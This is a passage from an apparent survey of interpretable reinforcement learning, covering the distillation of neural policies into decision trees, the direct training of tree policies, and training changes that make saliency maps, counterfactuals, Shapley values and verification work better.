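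$$U - \eta\,\big(\pi_T(a|s) - \pi_S(a|s)\big)^2$$

If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4, the squared difference is 0.25, and with η = 10 the penalty is 2.5. FIPE plays a round with a mixture of student and teacher, fits a new student and keeps it only if it scores better than the old one. It stores at most ten students and ranks them with short tests.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, using trees and support vector machines, classifiers that are usually harder to read than trees.

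| Method | Agreement, 3 against 3 | Wins, 3 against 3 | Agreement, 8 against 8 | Wins, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, VIPER agreed with the teacher less often than DAgger did but won about as many games. In the larger battle, VIPER almost never won, so weighting by lost value doesn't guarantee a good replacement. Liu and colleagues think VIPER discarded too many useful samples. The support vector machine in the larger battle agreed with the teacher slightly less often than FIPE's tree did but won more than three times as many games.

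They argue that the penalty shouldn't reduce the return because it shrinks to zero as the data grow, but this holds only if the student can represent the teacher. A small tree usually can't, and then η determines how much return it gives up for agreement.

Dispoto and colleagues combine the same two aims for linear students. Their algorithm maximizes the student's expected advantage under the teacher minus η times the squared differences between the student's and teacher's action probabilities. Unlike DAgger, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it can work when the teacher is no longer available if the recordings include the teacher's Q-values and action probabilities.

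A test on a balancing task shows when the advantage helps. The agent had 100 numbered actions, but several of them applied nearly the same force. Behaviour cloning penalises a student for picking a different action even when its effect is nearly the same. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made it less variable. On the mountain car task, where small mistakes do little harm, the probability term alone was enough.

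Dispoto and colleagues derive their objective from a lower bound on the student's return, but the theory doesn't determine the balance between the objective's two terms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the difference in probabilities by 495,000. Their experiments used an η of 0.01 or 0.001.

They say that their student imitates the teacher less closely when little is at stake, and count this as a benefit because it allows a simpler rule. But when the student is a surrogate used to explain the teacher, that simpler rule may not be the one the teacher follows.

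### Several agents at once

When several agents work together, a small mistake by one can spoil another's plan. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) extends VIPER to such teams with two methods. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains one tree at a time while the original networks control all the other agents.

MAVIPER trains the trees together:

1. All the trees act, and the teachers label every agent's action.
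2. Each agent's weight for a state is the value it would lose by its worst action, averaged over what the others might do.
3. The trees take turns to grow by one level.
4. Before each turn, MAVIPER predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each training state. It drops states where too few trees would match their teachers, since one correct action may be worth little if the rest of the team gets it wrong.

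In one test task, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders attended mostly to different targets, while both of IVIPER's attended mostly to the real one. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER succeeded 77% of the time and IVIPER 33%.

Milani and colleagues measure how well the trees perform, not how closely they match the networks, because they intend the trees to replace the networks. The way MAVIPER's trees divide the targets may have come from the joint training, so it is weak evidence that the networks divided them the same way. IVIPER's setup is more suitable for explaining one agent in a team of networks, because the agent's teammates behave as they really do.

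### Different training for replacements and surrogates

Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor task in which, of two students, the one that earns more reward agrees with the teacher less often. In a version with ten steps, the teacher walks left from the middle and turns down just before the end to collect a reward of 30. The far right end gives a reward of 29.5. A student that always walks left matches the teacher in nine of its ten steps, but misses the turn and gets no reward. A student that always walks right matches the teacher only at the last step and gets 29.5. The second student could therefore replace the teacher with little loss of reward, but its policy is a false description of how the teacher behaves.

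The training objective can also change which inputs seem to matter. Li and colleagues distilled an agent for a commercial fighting game into two trees, one trained on advantages and the other by cloning. The advantage-trained tree relied mostly on the current stage of a combination attack, while the cloned tree relied more on basic information such as the distance to the opponent. They consider the advantage-trained tree's account more reasonable, and that tree also earned a slightly higher return. But training on advantages directs a tree's tests to situations where the choice of attack matters most, so the tree may leave out inputs that the teacher uses in other situations.

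The choice of training states involves a similar conflict. In Pong, Li and colleagues found that a version of VIPER scored −7.6 when trained only on states the teacher visited and 21.0 when the student's states were included, so a student meant to replace the teacher needs those states. But the teacher may never reach some of them, and a small tree must still use some of its tests to handle them. Trees trained with Li and colleagues' own objective on only the teacher's states played about as well as VIPER's, and the states they visited were much closer to the teacher's (a distance of 0.09 compared with 0.34).

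| Decision | For a replacement | For a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| States | Include those the student reaches | Mainly those the teacher reaches |
| Labels | The teacher's top action | Its probabilities, if it acts on them |
| Weights | The value lost by each mistake | Equal weights, or a strong charge for any disagreement |
| Selection | Return on new episodes | Agreement on new episodes played by the teacher |

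Equal weights can also mislead, because common, easy states can hide errors in rare, dangerous ones. Reporting agreement separately for low-stakes and high-stakes states reveals both problems. In the earlier example, test A would score 100% and 50%, and test B 50% and 100%. If a surrogate small enough to read can't do well on both, a second tree for the high-stakes states may explain the teacher better than one tree for all states.

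## Training a readable policy without a teacher

Researchers can avoid the gap between teacher and student by training a tree, formula or program directly on the task's reward, so that people read the same policy that learned the task.

A small tree trained this way can also beat one that copies an expert, because the best small policy may be very different from the best policy overall. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives an example in which an agent has to reach an exit. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. Another policy takes 13.3 steps and needs only depth 2, but a depth-2 student trained to copy the best policy won't necessarily learn this simpler one.

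*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani et al., 2021) uses a driving task to show how much reward a student can lose by copying an expert. The road is 50 units long and has three lanes. One lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit, and each pothole in the other two subtracts 5 points. An expert weaves between the potholes. A tree too shallow to weave can still score 45 points by staying in the safe lane, and directly trained trees did so. Shallow trees distilled with VIPER attempted to weave and scored much less.

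### Information loss

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, use the term information loss for the drop in return when researchers convert a trained model into the simpler model that people read:

$$\text{loss} = R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{read}}$$

They measured it for networks distilled into ordinary trees, for soft trees made hard after training, and for their own method, SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree from the start. In the table, the number before each arrow is the trained model's return on validation episodes, and the number after it is the readable tree's return on test episodes.

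| Task | Network to tree of depth 5 | Network to tree of depth 8 | Soft tree to hard tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 | −79 → −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 | −9 → −57 |
| Mountain Car | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 | 87 → 94 |
| Pendulum | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 | −305 → −323 |
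| Average effect size | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in average return divided by the spread of the returns. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average effect sizes are less informative than the returns because one task can dominate them. For the depth-5 trees, Pendulum has an effect size of 13.1, and without it the average falls from 3.4 to about 1.0.

SYMPOL's trees need no conversion, so their information loss is zero by design. The small changes in the last column come from using different episodes, and perhaps from choosing the training settings by their validation returns.

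Despite its name, information loss measures only return, so a low loss is good evidence that a student can replace its network but weak evidence that it can serve as a surrogate to explain that network. The power-grid tree, for example, had a negative loss but relied on different inputs than its network did.

### Soft trees made hard

Gradient descent can also train a soft tree directly on reward. Silva, Gombolay and colleagues did this with PPO in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. To make the trained tree readable, they kept only the input with the largest weight in each test, rescaled the threshold to match, and reduced each leaf to its most probable action.

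Hardening can change what the tree does. Suppose a soft test leads mostly to "push right" when 0.6θ + 0.5ω is above 0, where θ is a pole's lean to the right and ω is its angular velocity. If the pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging back to the left (ω = −0.2), the sum is −0.07 and the tree pushes left. The hardened test checks only whether θ is above 0, so the tree pushes right.

In Silva and colleagues' experiments, hardening barely changed the return on CartPole, which went from 500 to 499.5, but on Lunar Lander the return fell from 97.9 to −88. On all four tasks, their hardened trees still beat ordinary trees fitted to the best model's actions. Marton and colleagues found the reverse on CartPole, where their hardened trees scored 128 and their distilled trees scored at least 446. Because results vary this much, each hardened tree needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

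### How SYMPOL trains a hard tree

SYMPOL avoids hardening by keeping the tree hard throughout training. It writes the tree as arithmetic. If each test b equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, a tree with three tests and four leaves is

$$\pi(s) = b_1b_2\,a_1 + b_1(1-b_2)\,a_2 + (1-b_1)b_3\,a_3 + (1-b_1)(1-b_3)\,a_4$$

Exactly one of the four products is 1, so the output is the content of a single leaf. Each a holds action probabilities or, for continuous actions, an average action. The test itself is

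$$b = \text{round}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)}}\right)$$

where x is the input and τ the threshold. Each test also keeps a score for every input and uses the input with the highest score.

Rounding normally blocks gradient descent, because a small change in τ almost never changes b. SYMPOL therefore rounds when it computes the action but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, a technique called a straight-through operator.

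For example, suppose a tree applies a force of 1 if velocity is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and the velocity is 0.3. The curve inside the brackets gives 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the force is −1. The true gradient is zero, but on the unrounded curve, lowering the threshold by 0.01 would raise the force by about 0.005. If a force of 1 would have earned more reward, training lowers the threshold step by step, and the force switches to 1 once the threshold drops below 0.3.

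*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) points out that gradient descent, unlike CART, can adjust all the tests in a tree together. But the straight-through gradient is an approximation, so SYMPOL isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

Training a hard tree is also unstable, since a change to the top test can send most states down different paths. Marton and colleagues made four changes to deal with this:

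- **A neural critic.** PPO trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the value of each state. SYMPOL's actor is a tree, but its critic is an ordinary network. Nobody has to read the critic, because it plays no part in choosing actions after training.
- **Growing rollouts.** The agent collects a small amount of experience before each early update, then more and more, up to 128 times the starting amount. A poor policy needs frequent corrections, while a good one needs more varied data.
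- **Growing batches.** The number of examples behind each gradient step grows at the same rate, which makes later steps less noisy.
- **Weight decay.** A penalty keeps the input scores and leaf values small, so the tree can still switch to a different input late in training. The thresholds have no such penalty.

They then removed one change at a time and rescaled the average return to between about 0 and 1. The full method scored 0.99, compared with 0.87 without weight decay, 0.60 with fixed rollouts, 0.37 with fixed batches and 0.08 when the critic had to use the same architecture as the actor. A readable policy may therefore still depend on a large network during training.

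### SYMPOL's returns and tree sizes

SYMPOL did much better than the distilled trees on Lunar Lander and Pendulum, and somewhat better on CartPole. On Acrobot and Mountain Car, the depth-8 distilled trees did about as well. SYMPOL clearly beat distillation in two of five small grid worlds. In one of these, a room with a strip of lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.95, the depth-8 trees 0.80 and the network itself 0.76.

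After Marton and colleagues removed tests whose answers were already certain, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The distilled trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. The hardened soft trees averaged only 16.5 nodes, but they performed badly. One SYMPOL tree for the mountain car pushes left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive, and the car's position mainly determines how hard it pushes. In a grid world, another tree showed that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

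Marton and colleagues put the distilled trees at a disadvantage by cloning them from 25 episodes of the teacher's play, about 12,500 states, instead of using DAgger. On the three tasks with discrete actions they also tried VIPER, which helped little, scoring 480 on CartPole and −169 on Lunar Lander at depth 8. VIPER can't handle Pendulum's continuous actions, so the table has no stronger distillation result for that task, where the gap is largest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' ordinary tree, apparently no larger than Marton and colleagues' depth-8 trees, came close to its teacher on Pendulum, so better training data might have closed much of the gap.

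SYMPOL also averages only −57 on Lunar Lander, far below the network's 241, and better training may not close this gap. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees testing one input at a time may not suit physical tasks.

### Refitting the tree after each batch

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train a tree on reward without passing gradients through it. Their method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

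1. The tree acts for 10,000 steps, and a neural critic helps to estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. DTPO computes new target probabilities for each state, raising those of actions that did better than expected.
3. It fits a completely new regression tree to these targets and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective.

DTPO still needs a small conversion at the end, when it reduces each leaf to its most probable action. To limit the resulting loss in performance, it tests the converted tree every ten rounds during training and returns the best one found.

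Each batch must contain enough states to reproduce the previous tree's whole policy, or the new tree will lose part of it. Larger trees and harder tasks therefore need larger batches, and Vos and Verwer suggest 50,000 steps for complex tasks. DTPO can also converge to a policy that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

### Asking about an input as an action

Topin and colleagues change the task so that any policy for it is a decision tree. In their version, the agent observes only a lower and an upper bound for each input, not the state itself. It can either act or take a small penalty to test whether an input is above some value.

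Suppose the mountain car's position and velocity both range from 0 to 1, and its velocity is 0.7. At first, the agent has only the bounds 0 and 1 for each input. It tests whether velocity is above 0.5, and the bounds on velocity narrow to 0.5 and 1. It then pushes right, the car moves, and the bounds reset to 0 and 1. The same test results always lead to the same next test or action, so following both possible results of every test produces the full tree. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests and keeps the tree small.

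An ordinary network can learn this task, and the critic can use the full state during training. In a crafting task with seven items, the resulting trees had a depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER, and achieved nearly the same reward. But Topin and colleagues tested the method only on CartPole and two small tasks of their own.

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found that training a decision tree policy without a teacher can fail even on simple problems. They asked agents to classify 16 points with two inputs, which a tree of depth 2 can do perfectly. None of the deep reinforcement learning algorithms they tried found that tree consistently. The agent has to choose well without seeing the state or remembering earlier steps, and there is no reliable general method for learning such policies.

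The number of situations also grows quickly. With d inputs, p possible thresholds per input and at most M questions in a row, there can be up to (2pd)^M sets of bounds. For eight inputs, three thresholds per input and four questions, the limit is about 5.3 million.

### Searching for the best small tree

If the task is small and fully known, a solver can look for the best tree of a given size and prove that no other tree does better. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It maximises

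$$\sum_s \sum_a x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$$

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and x_{s,a} is how often the agent takes that action there, with later visits discounted. One set of constraints makes these frequencies follow the task's transition probabilities. Another makes each test use one input and one threshold and gives each leaf one action. A final set makes x_{s,a} zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

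As the solver searches, it keeps lowering an upper bound on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree found so far reaches this bound, that tree is provably optimal.

Vos and Verwer ran this method on 13 tasks with trees of at most seven tests. Within two hours, the solver proved on seven tasks that its tree was the best possible within that size limit. On eight tasks, the solver's tree performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. Its trees did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 tasks, even though VIPER had a perfect teacher.

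The largest gains over VIPER came partly from leaving out decisions that a small tree doesn't need. In one task, the agent must cross a frozen lake, a 12×12 grid with holes, and sometimes slips sideways. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 1, VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver's tree 0.68. VIPER used some of its tree's leaves to copy the teacher's moves on the right side of the lake, but an agent following that tree never reached the right side and fell into holes on the left.

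Exact search does not scale beyond a few thousand states. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states, which required more than 61,000 variables. After two hours, the solver's best tree scored 0.43, compared with 0.80 for VIPER. The method also needs every transition probability, which few practical tasks provide.

Later work partly relaxes these limits. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for those value estimates. The researchers report that this is about ten times as fast, but it still requires the full model of the task. *In Search of Trees* (2024) requires only the ability to run the system, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of possible tests.

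### Why people still use a teacher

Neural networks are easier to train than trees. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using trees of up to 16 leaves. The results depended mostly on how well VIPER's teacher performed. With a good teacher, VIPER often scored higher, as on the large frozen lake, where it scored 0.62 and DTPO scored 0.15. VIPER failed when its teacher did. On a three-dimensional navigation task, both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3.

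Much of the measured information loss also comes from keeping the tree small enough for people to read, because Ringer and Tokic found that distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks. If no small tree works, researchers with a trained network can try another kind of student, such as a linear policy or a tree with linear leaves, without solving the task again.

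One teacher can also serve many students. Marton and colleagues distilled the same network at two depths, whereas changing the depth of a SYMPOL tree means training it again. Retraining took about 30 seconds per million steps on fast simulators, but it can take a long time on slow ones. A shared teacher makes it easier to study how architecture affects an explanation, because two trees trained directly may rely on different inputs only because they learned different ways to do the task.

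None of the direct methods can explain an agent that is already in use. A SYMPOL tree trained on the same task would be a new policy with its own decision rules, as different mountain-car policies show. If the existing agent must stay in service, or if an investigator wants to know why it acted as it did last month, only a readable policy trained to copy it could help.

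## Changing the training to suit the explanation method

A student that copies an existing agent can be another neural network instead of a tree or a formula. This network can be trained so that a particular explanation method works better on it, and the changes to the training depend on the method.

| Explanation method | Change to the training | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Penalise gradients on inputs that seem unimportant | The map looks cleaner, but the student still uses those inputs |
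| Counterfactuals | Give the student a short list of named inputs | The teacher may react differently from the student |
| Shapley values | Fit the student in states where the action is about to change | Shapley values may pick out the wrong states |
| Decision tree | Penalise networks that only a large tree can copy | The tree and the network still disagree in some states |
| Formal verification | Keep the network's units from switching on or off | The proof covers only the student |
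| Analysis of internal activity | Penalise connections, or train on more varied levels | The student's internal structure may differ from the teacher's |

### Cleaner saliency maps

Gradient maps are fast but noisy, while perturbation maps are cleaner but slow. In 2022 Xing and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both with a method called DIGR, short for distillation with selective input gradient regularization. It works as follows:

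1. The teacher acts, and DIGR computes perturbation maps for 1,000 to 10,000 of the frames it sees. It divides each map by its highest score, so scores run from 0 to 1.
2. A new network, the student, starts from random weights and acts in the environment. The teacher supplies its action probabilities for the states the student reaches.
3. On the stored frames, DIGR computes the student's gradient scores, scales them in the same way and penalises them wherever the teacher's perturbation score is low.

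The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(P_i \le \lambda)\,G_i\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_S}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_T(s)\,\|\,\pi_S(s))\big]$$

Here D is the set of stored frames, N is the number of inputs, P_i is the teacher's perturbation score for input i, and G_i is the student's gradient score. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if P_i is at or below the threshold λ, and 0 otherwise. The second term is ordinary policy distillation, and α sets its weight.

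Suppose a frame has four inputs with perturbation scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.02, and the student's gradient scores for them are 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. Only the last two perturbation scores are below 0.1, the threshold Xing and colleagues used, so the penalty is (0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 0.275.

The penalty would be zero if the gradient scores were 0, 1, 0 and 0, even though the first input influenced the teacher most. Only the distillation term encourages the student to keep using that input.

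The gradient score itself has a blind spot. Before scaling, it is

$$\Big|\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i}\Big|$$

Suppose the probabilities for left, right and coast are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and raising an input moves probability from the left action to the right action. The two changes cancel, so the input scores zero. The map can therefore miss the input that determines the choice between two equally likely actions, and that input may be what the reader wants to find.

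Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on three tasks: fetching a green object in a small room, playing Breakout and driving on a simulated highway. The students performed about as well as their teachers, which fetched the object every time and averaged 320 points on Breakout. The students' gradient maps mainly marked the agent and the green object in the room, the paddle and the ball in Breakout, and nearby cars on the highway.

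The speed gain matters most for driving, where a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds. A perturbation map took 0.97 seconds, during which about 19 more frames arrived, while a gradient map took 0.002 seconds.

Xing and colleagues scored the maps on 10,000 states from the fetching task. They counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty squares as unimportant, and left out the walls and the distractors. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

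| Map | Network | Total score on important pixels | Total score on empty squares | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Teacher | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation | Teacher | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Perturbation | Teacher | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradient | DIGR student | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that ignores negative signals on the way back through the network. It did almost as well as DIGR without any new training, so an engineer should probably try it before training a student.

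The test also favours DIGR. The teacher's perturbation scores are usually low on empty squares, so the training had already penalised the student's gradients there. The result shows that the penalty worked as designed, but it doesn't establish that the maps are correct.

Some later work leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a separate network to explain it. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes a model that produces one saliency map for each action, and Beechey and Şimşek take a similar approach to Shapley values. The separate network's explanations can still be wrong.

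### Counterfactuals from a student, checked on the teacher

Gradients can also guide a search for counterfactuals, changing the input step by step until the action changes. On images, this search tends to produce tiny, scattered pixel changes that flip the action but mean nothing to a person. Methods that generate a whole new image can instead draw things that break the environment's rules, such as a second paddle in Pong or a car beside the road.

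Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoid searching in pixels:

1. They train a teacher that plays from images.
2. They distil it into a student that reads a short list of positions and velocities.
3. They use gradients to find a small change to this list that makes the student choose a different action.
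4. They draw the changed list as images and show them to the teacher. The counterfactual counts as valid only if the teacher switches to the same action as the student.

The student has two hidden layers of 256 units, so it isn't readable, and nobody needs to read it. It only proposes counterfactuals for the teacher to confirm or reject. The search minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(\pi_S(\sigma') - a'\big)^2 + \text{dist}(\sigma, \sigma')$$

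where σ is the original list, σ′ the changed one, a′ the action wanted and π_S(σ′) the student's output. A higher λ puts more weight on reaching the new action and less on keeping the change small. With a PPO teacher on the highway task, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 cut the share of valid counterfactuals from 97% to 22%.

The nearest counterfactual also depends on the units of the inputs. For the mountain-car formula at x = −0.5 and v = −0.02, the nearest state that changes the action is the one given earlier, with almost the same position and a velocity of −0.009. Rescaling both inputs by their ranges changes the nearest such state to one with a position of −0.56 and a velocity of −0.012. Both answers are correct, but only the second suggests that position matters.

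The table shows how often the counterfactuals changed the teacher's action as intended. The figure in brackets is for the better of two methods that generate images.

| Teacher | Highway | Roundabout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97% (88%) | 68% (28%) | 76% (96%) |
| DQN | 87% (100%) | 61% (82%) | 89% (92%) |
| PPO | 97% (81%) | 87% (73%) | 92% (85%) |

The student-based method had a lower success rate in four of the nine cases. But it changed less than 2% of the pixels, while the other methods changed between 57% and 100%. A counterfactual that changes most of the picture gives the reader little idea of what mattered.

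A poor student makes this method less efficient but doesn't make its confirmed results false. If the teacher switches action when a car moves closer, that result holds however poor the student is. However, a smaller change might have been enough to make the teacher switch, and when several things change at once, some may be unnecessary. In one example, the counterfactual for "slower" placed one car behind the agent and another in front. Undoing each change in turn would show whether the teacher had reacted to both cars.

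The search minimises only the two terms above, and neither rules out overlapping cars or a car off the road, although Samadi and colleagues say that their method guarantees plausible counterfactuals. Small changes make overlaps and off-road cars less likely, and a simulator could check for them.

They also collected many counterfactuals, converted positions and speeds into the time left before a collision, and fitted a decision tree to the results. Two of the rules they print for the PPO driver are:

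- Move right if the time is below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right.
- Move left if the time is below 10.48 on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right.

With times of 5, 3 and 3, both rules apply and give opposite actions. The paths of a decision tree cannot overlap, so the printed rules must leave out some of the tree's conditions. Samadi and colleagues describe the rules as considerably simplified.

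### SILVER and training at the boundary

Samadi and colleagues fitted their tree to counterfactuals because an agent may spend little time near the points where its action changes. A student trained on ordinary play may therefore put those boundaries in the wrong place. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents SILVER, a method that also trains a student near the boundaries but uses Shapley values to find them.

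1. The teacher plays 100 episodes, and SILVER computes the Shapley value of every input in the sampled states. A state's values form its Shapley vector.
2. K-means clustering, which groups nearby points, sorts the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, SILVER looks for boundary points, vectors about equally far from the two cluster centres.
4. It looks up the states that these vectors came from.
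5. It fits a linear formula to those states. The sign of the formula gives the action.

For step 3, the paper prints the criterion

$$\min_X \big(\|X-\mu_i\|^2 - \|X-\mu_j\|^2\big)$$

where X is a Shapley vector and μ_i and μ_j are the two centres. This needs an absolute value to work. With centres at 0 and 10 and points at 1, 5 and 9, the differences are −80, 0 and 80. The printed criterion picks the point at 1, deep inside the first cluster, when the boundary point is the one at 5.

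Even with that correction, the boundary points may not be states where the teacher is about to change its action. A state's Shapley values add up to its action minus the average action. If the two actions are numbered 0 and 1 and the teacher takes each half the time, every state's values add up to either −0.5 or 0.5. A vector equally far from both centres has an unusual mix of credit among the inputs, but a small change to the state it describes needn't change the action.

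On CartPole, the linear formulas from three teachers all reached the maximum score of 500 over ten test episodes. This is weak evidence for the method, since a decision tree with three tests can also solve CartPole.

On the mountain car, where Li and colleagues describe only two actions, each student pushes left when its formula is positive and right otherwise:

| Teacher | Formula |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.013x − v + 0.0033 |
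| PPO | 0.35x − v − 0.3 |
| A2C | 0.003x − v − 0.12 |

The DQN student makes sense. Near the bottom of the valley, it pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.003 and right otherwise. But in Gymnasium's units, the PPO and A2C formulas are negative everywhere, so those students would always push right and never get out of the valley. Li and colleagues report that both did better than their teachers, so these formulas probably use rescaled inputs. Without the scale, a reader can't work out what either policy does.

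Later versions of SILVER removed most of what made it different. With many actions, a boundary point can be close to several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action it belongs to. Qian and Zhao therefore label each boundary point with the teacher's action, and fit trees and logistic regression as well as linear regression. They still had only 36 training states for Ms. Pac-Man. In ReShap, Qian and colleagues drop the boundary points and train on every state the teacher visits. They still report Shapley values but no longer use them in training, which is now ordinary behaviour cloning.

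Shapley values can also be part of the model itself. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate its own Shapley values and add them up to make its prediction, so every prediction comes with an explanation without extra computation. The paper doesn't apply this to reinforcement learning. A student built this way would quickly explain its own choices, but not its teacher's.

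### Networks that a small tree can copy

Distilling a network into a small tree works badly if the network's policy is complicated. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, change the network's training so that a small tree can copy it more easily. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_W\; \lambda\,\Omega(W) + \sum_n \text{loss}(y_n, \hat y_n)$$

W is the list of the network's weights, y_n the correct answer for example n and ŷ_n the network's output. Ω(W) is the average number of tests an example passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs. If 80% of examples reach a leaf after one test and the rest after three, Ω(W) is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

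Suppose one network has a loss of 0.20 and needs a tree with an average path of 6 tests, while another has a loss of 0.23 and needs a tree with an average path of only 2. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.26 and 0.25, so the second network is better under the training objective.

The path length measures the effort of following one decision, so a network can have a low penalty even if its tree has many rarely used branches. Wu and colleagues chose it over the number of nodes because they didn't want to penalise a tree for handling a few unusual cases. Someone who wants to read the whole policy might prefer to penalise the number of nodes.

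Fitting a tree isn't a smooth operation, so gradient descent can't use Ω directly. Wu and colleagues train a small second network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and use its prediction as the penalty. They refit this predictor during training because the weights move away from the earlier examples. On a speech task, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with refitting, compared with 2,116 seconds for ordinary training. They refitted only once every 25 epochs, so the average was 2,191 seconds.

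*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a later paper on the same penalty, adds that the accuracy setting for the tree must stay fixed. Otherwise, a path could be short only because the tree fits the network badly.

Wu and colleagues tested the penalty on medical and speech predictions, not on reinforcement learning. When the trees were small, networks trained with it predicted better than networks with standard penalties on the weights, and usually better than trees trained alone. These results are for the networks, while the trees that people read gave the same answer as the networks in 81% to 93% of test cases.

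Agreement between the tree and the network was lowest, at 81%, for predicting which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. A clinician who looked at a tree for this outcome noticed that it gave a high risk of death to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some patients with organ failure. This led to useful ideas about what the data left out, but at that level of agreement, the pattern might have come from the tree and not the network.

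For a policy, one could add the penalty to the distillation loss. A new network would then copy the teacher, and a tree would copy the new network. Errors can build up across the two steps. If the new network agrees with the teacher in 95% of states and the tree agrees with the new network in 90%, the tree could agree with the teacher in anywhere from 85% to 95%. The tree therefore needs to be compared directly with the teacher, and also with a tree distilled from the teacher in one step. If the one-step tree does as well, the extra network is unnecessary.

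### Networks that are easier to verify

Verification becomes slow when many ReLU units might be on or off within the region an engineer wants to check. Suppose an input x ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and a unit computes 2x + 0.1. The sum ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so a verifier may have to consider both cases. If the constant were 0.3, the sum would range from 0.1 to 0.5 and the unit would always be on.

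A training penalty can encourage this by adding, for each unit that might switch, the smallest shift that would prevent switching, which is 0.1 in this example. If training fixes five of eight units this way, the worst case falls from 256 combinations to 8.

The drawback is that a unit that never switches within the checked region adds only a linear term there, so the student may smooth over sharp changes in the teacher's behaviour. Engineers usually check a region because mistakes there are dangerous, so accuracy is especially important there. The penalty makes sense only when the student will replace the teacher, because the engineer then wants to prove something about the student's own behaviour.

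### Sparse and modular networks

The most common way to make a network sparse is to use an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights to the loss. But a sparse network doesn't necessarily follow a simple rule. Wu and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on a task with two inputs and a curved boundary between two classes. No strength of the penalty gave both good predictions and a short tree. Weak penalties left the network with a complicated boundary, and strong ones reduced it to a straight line.

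Sparsity can also hide that the data don't show which input the teacher uses. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong were always at exactly the same height. A student could give the ball a weight of 1, give the paddle a weight of 1, or give each 0.5, and it would act the same way every time. The L1 penalty is 1 in all three cases, so which student results depends on chance. If training happens to keep only the paddle, the reader sees a simple rule based on the paddle, but the teacher may follow the ball.

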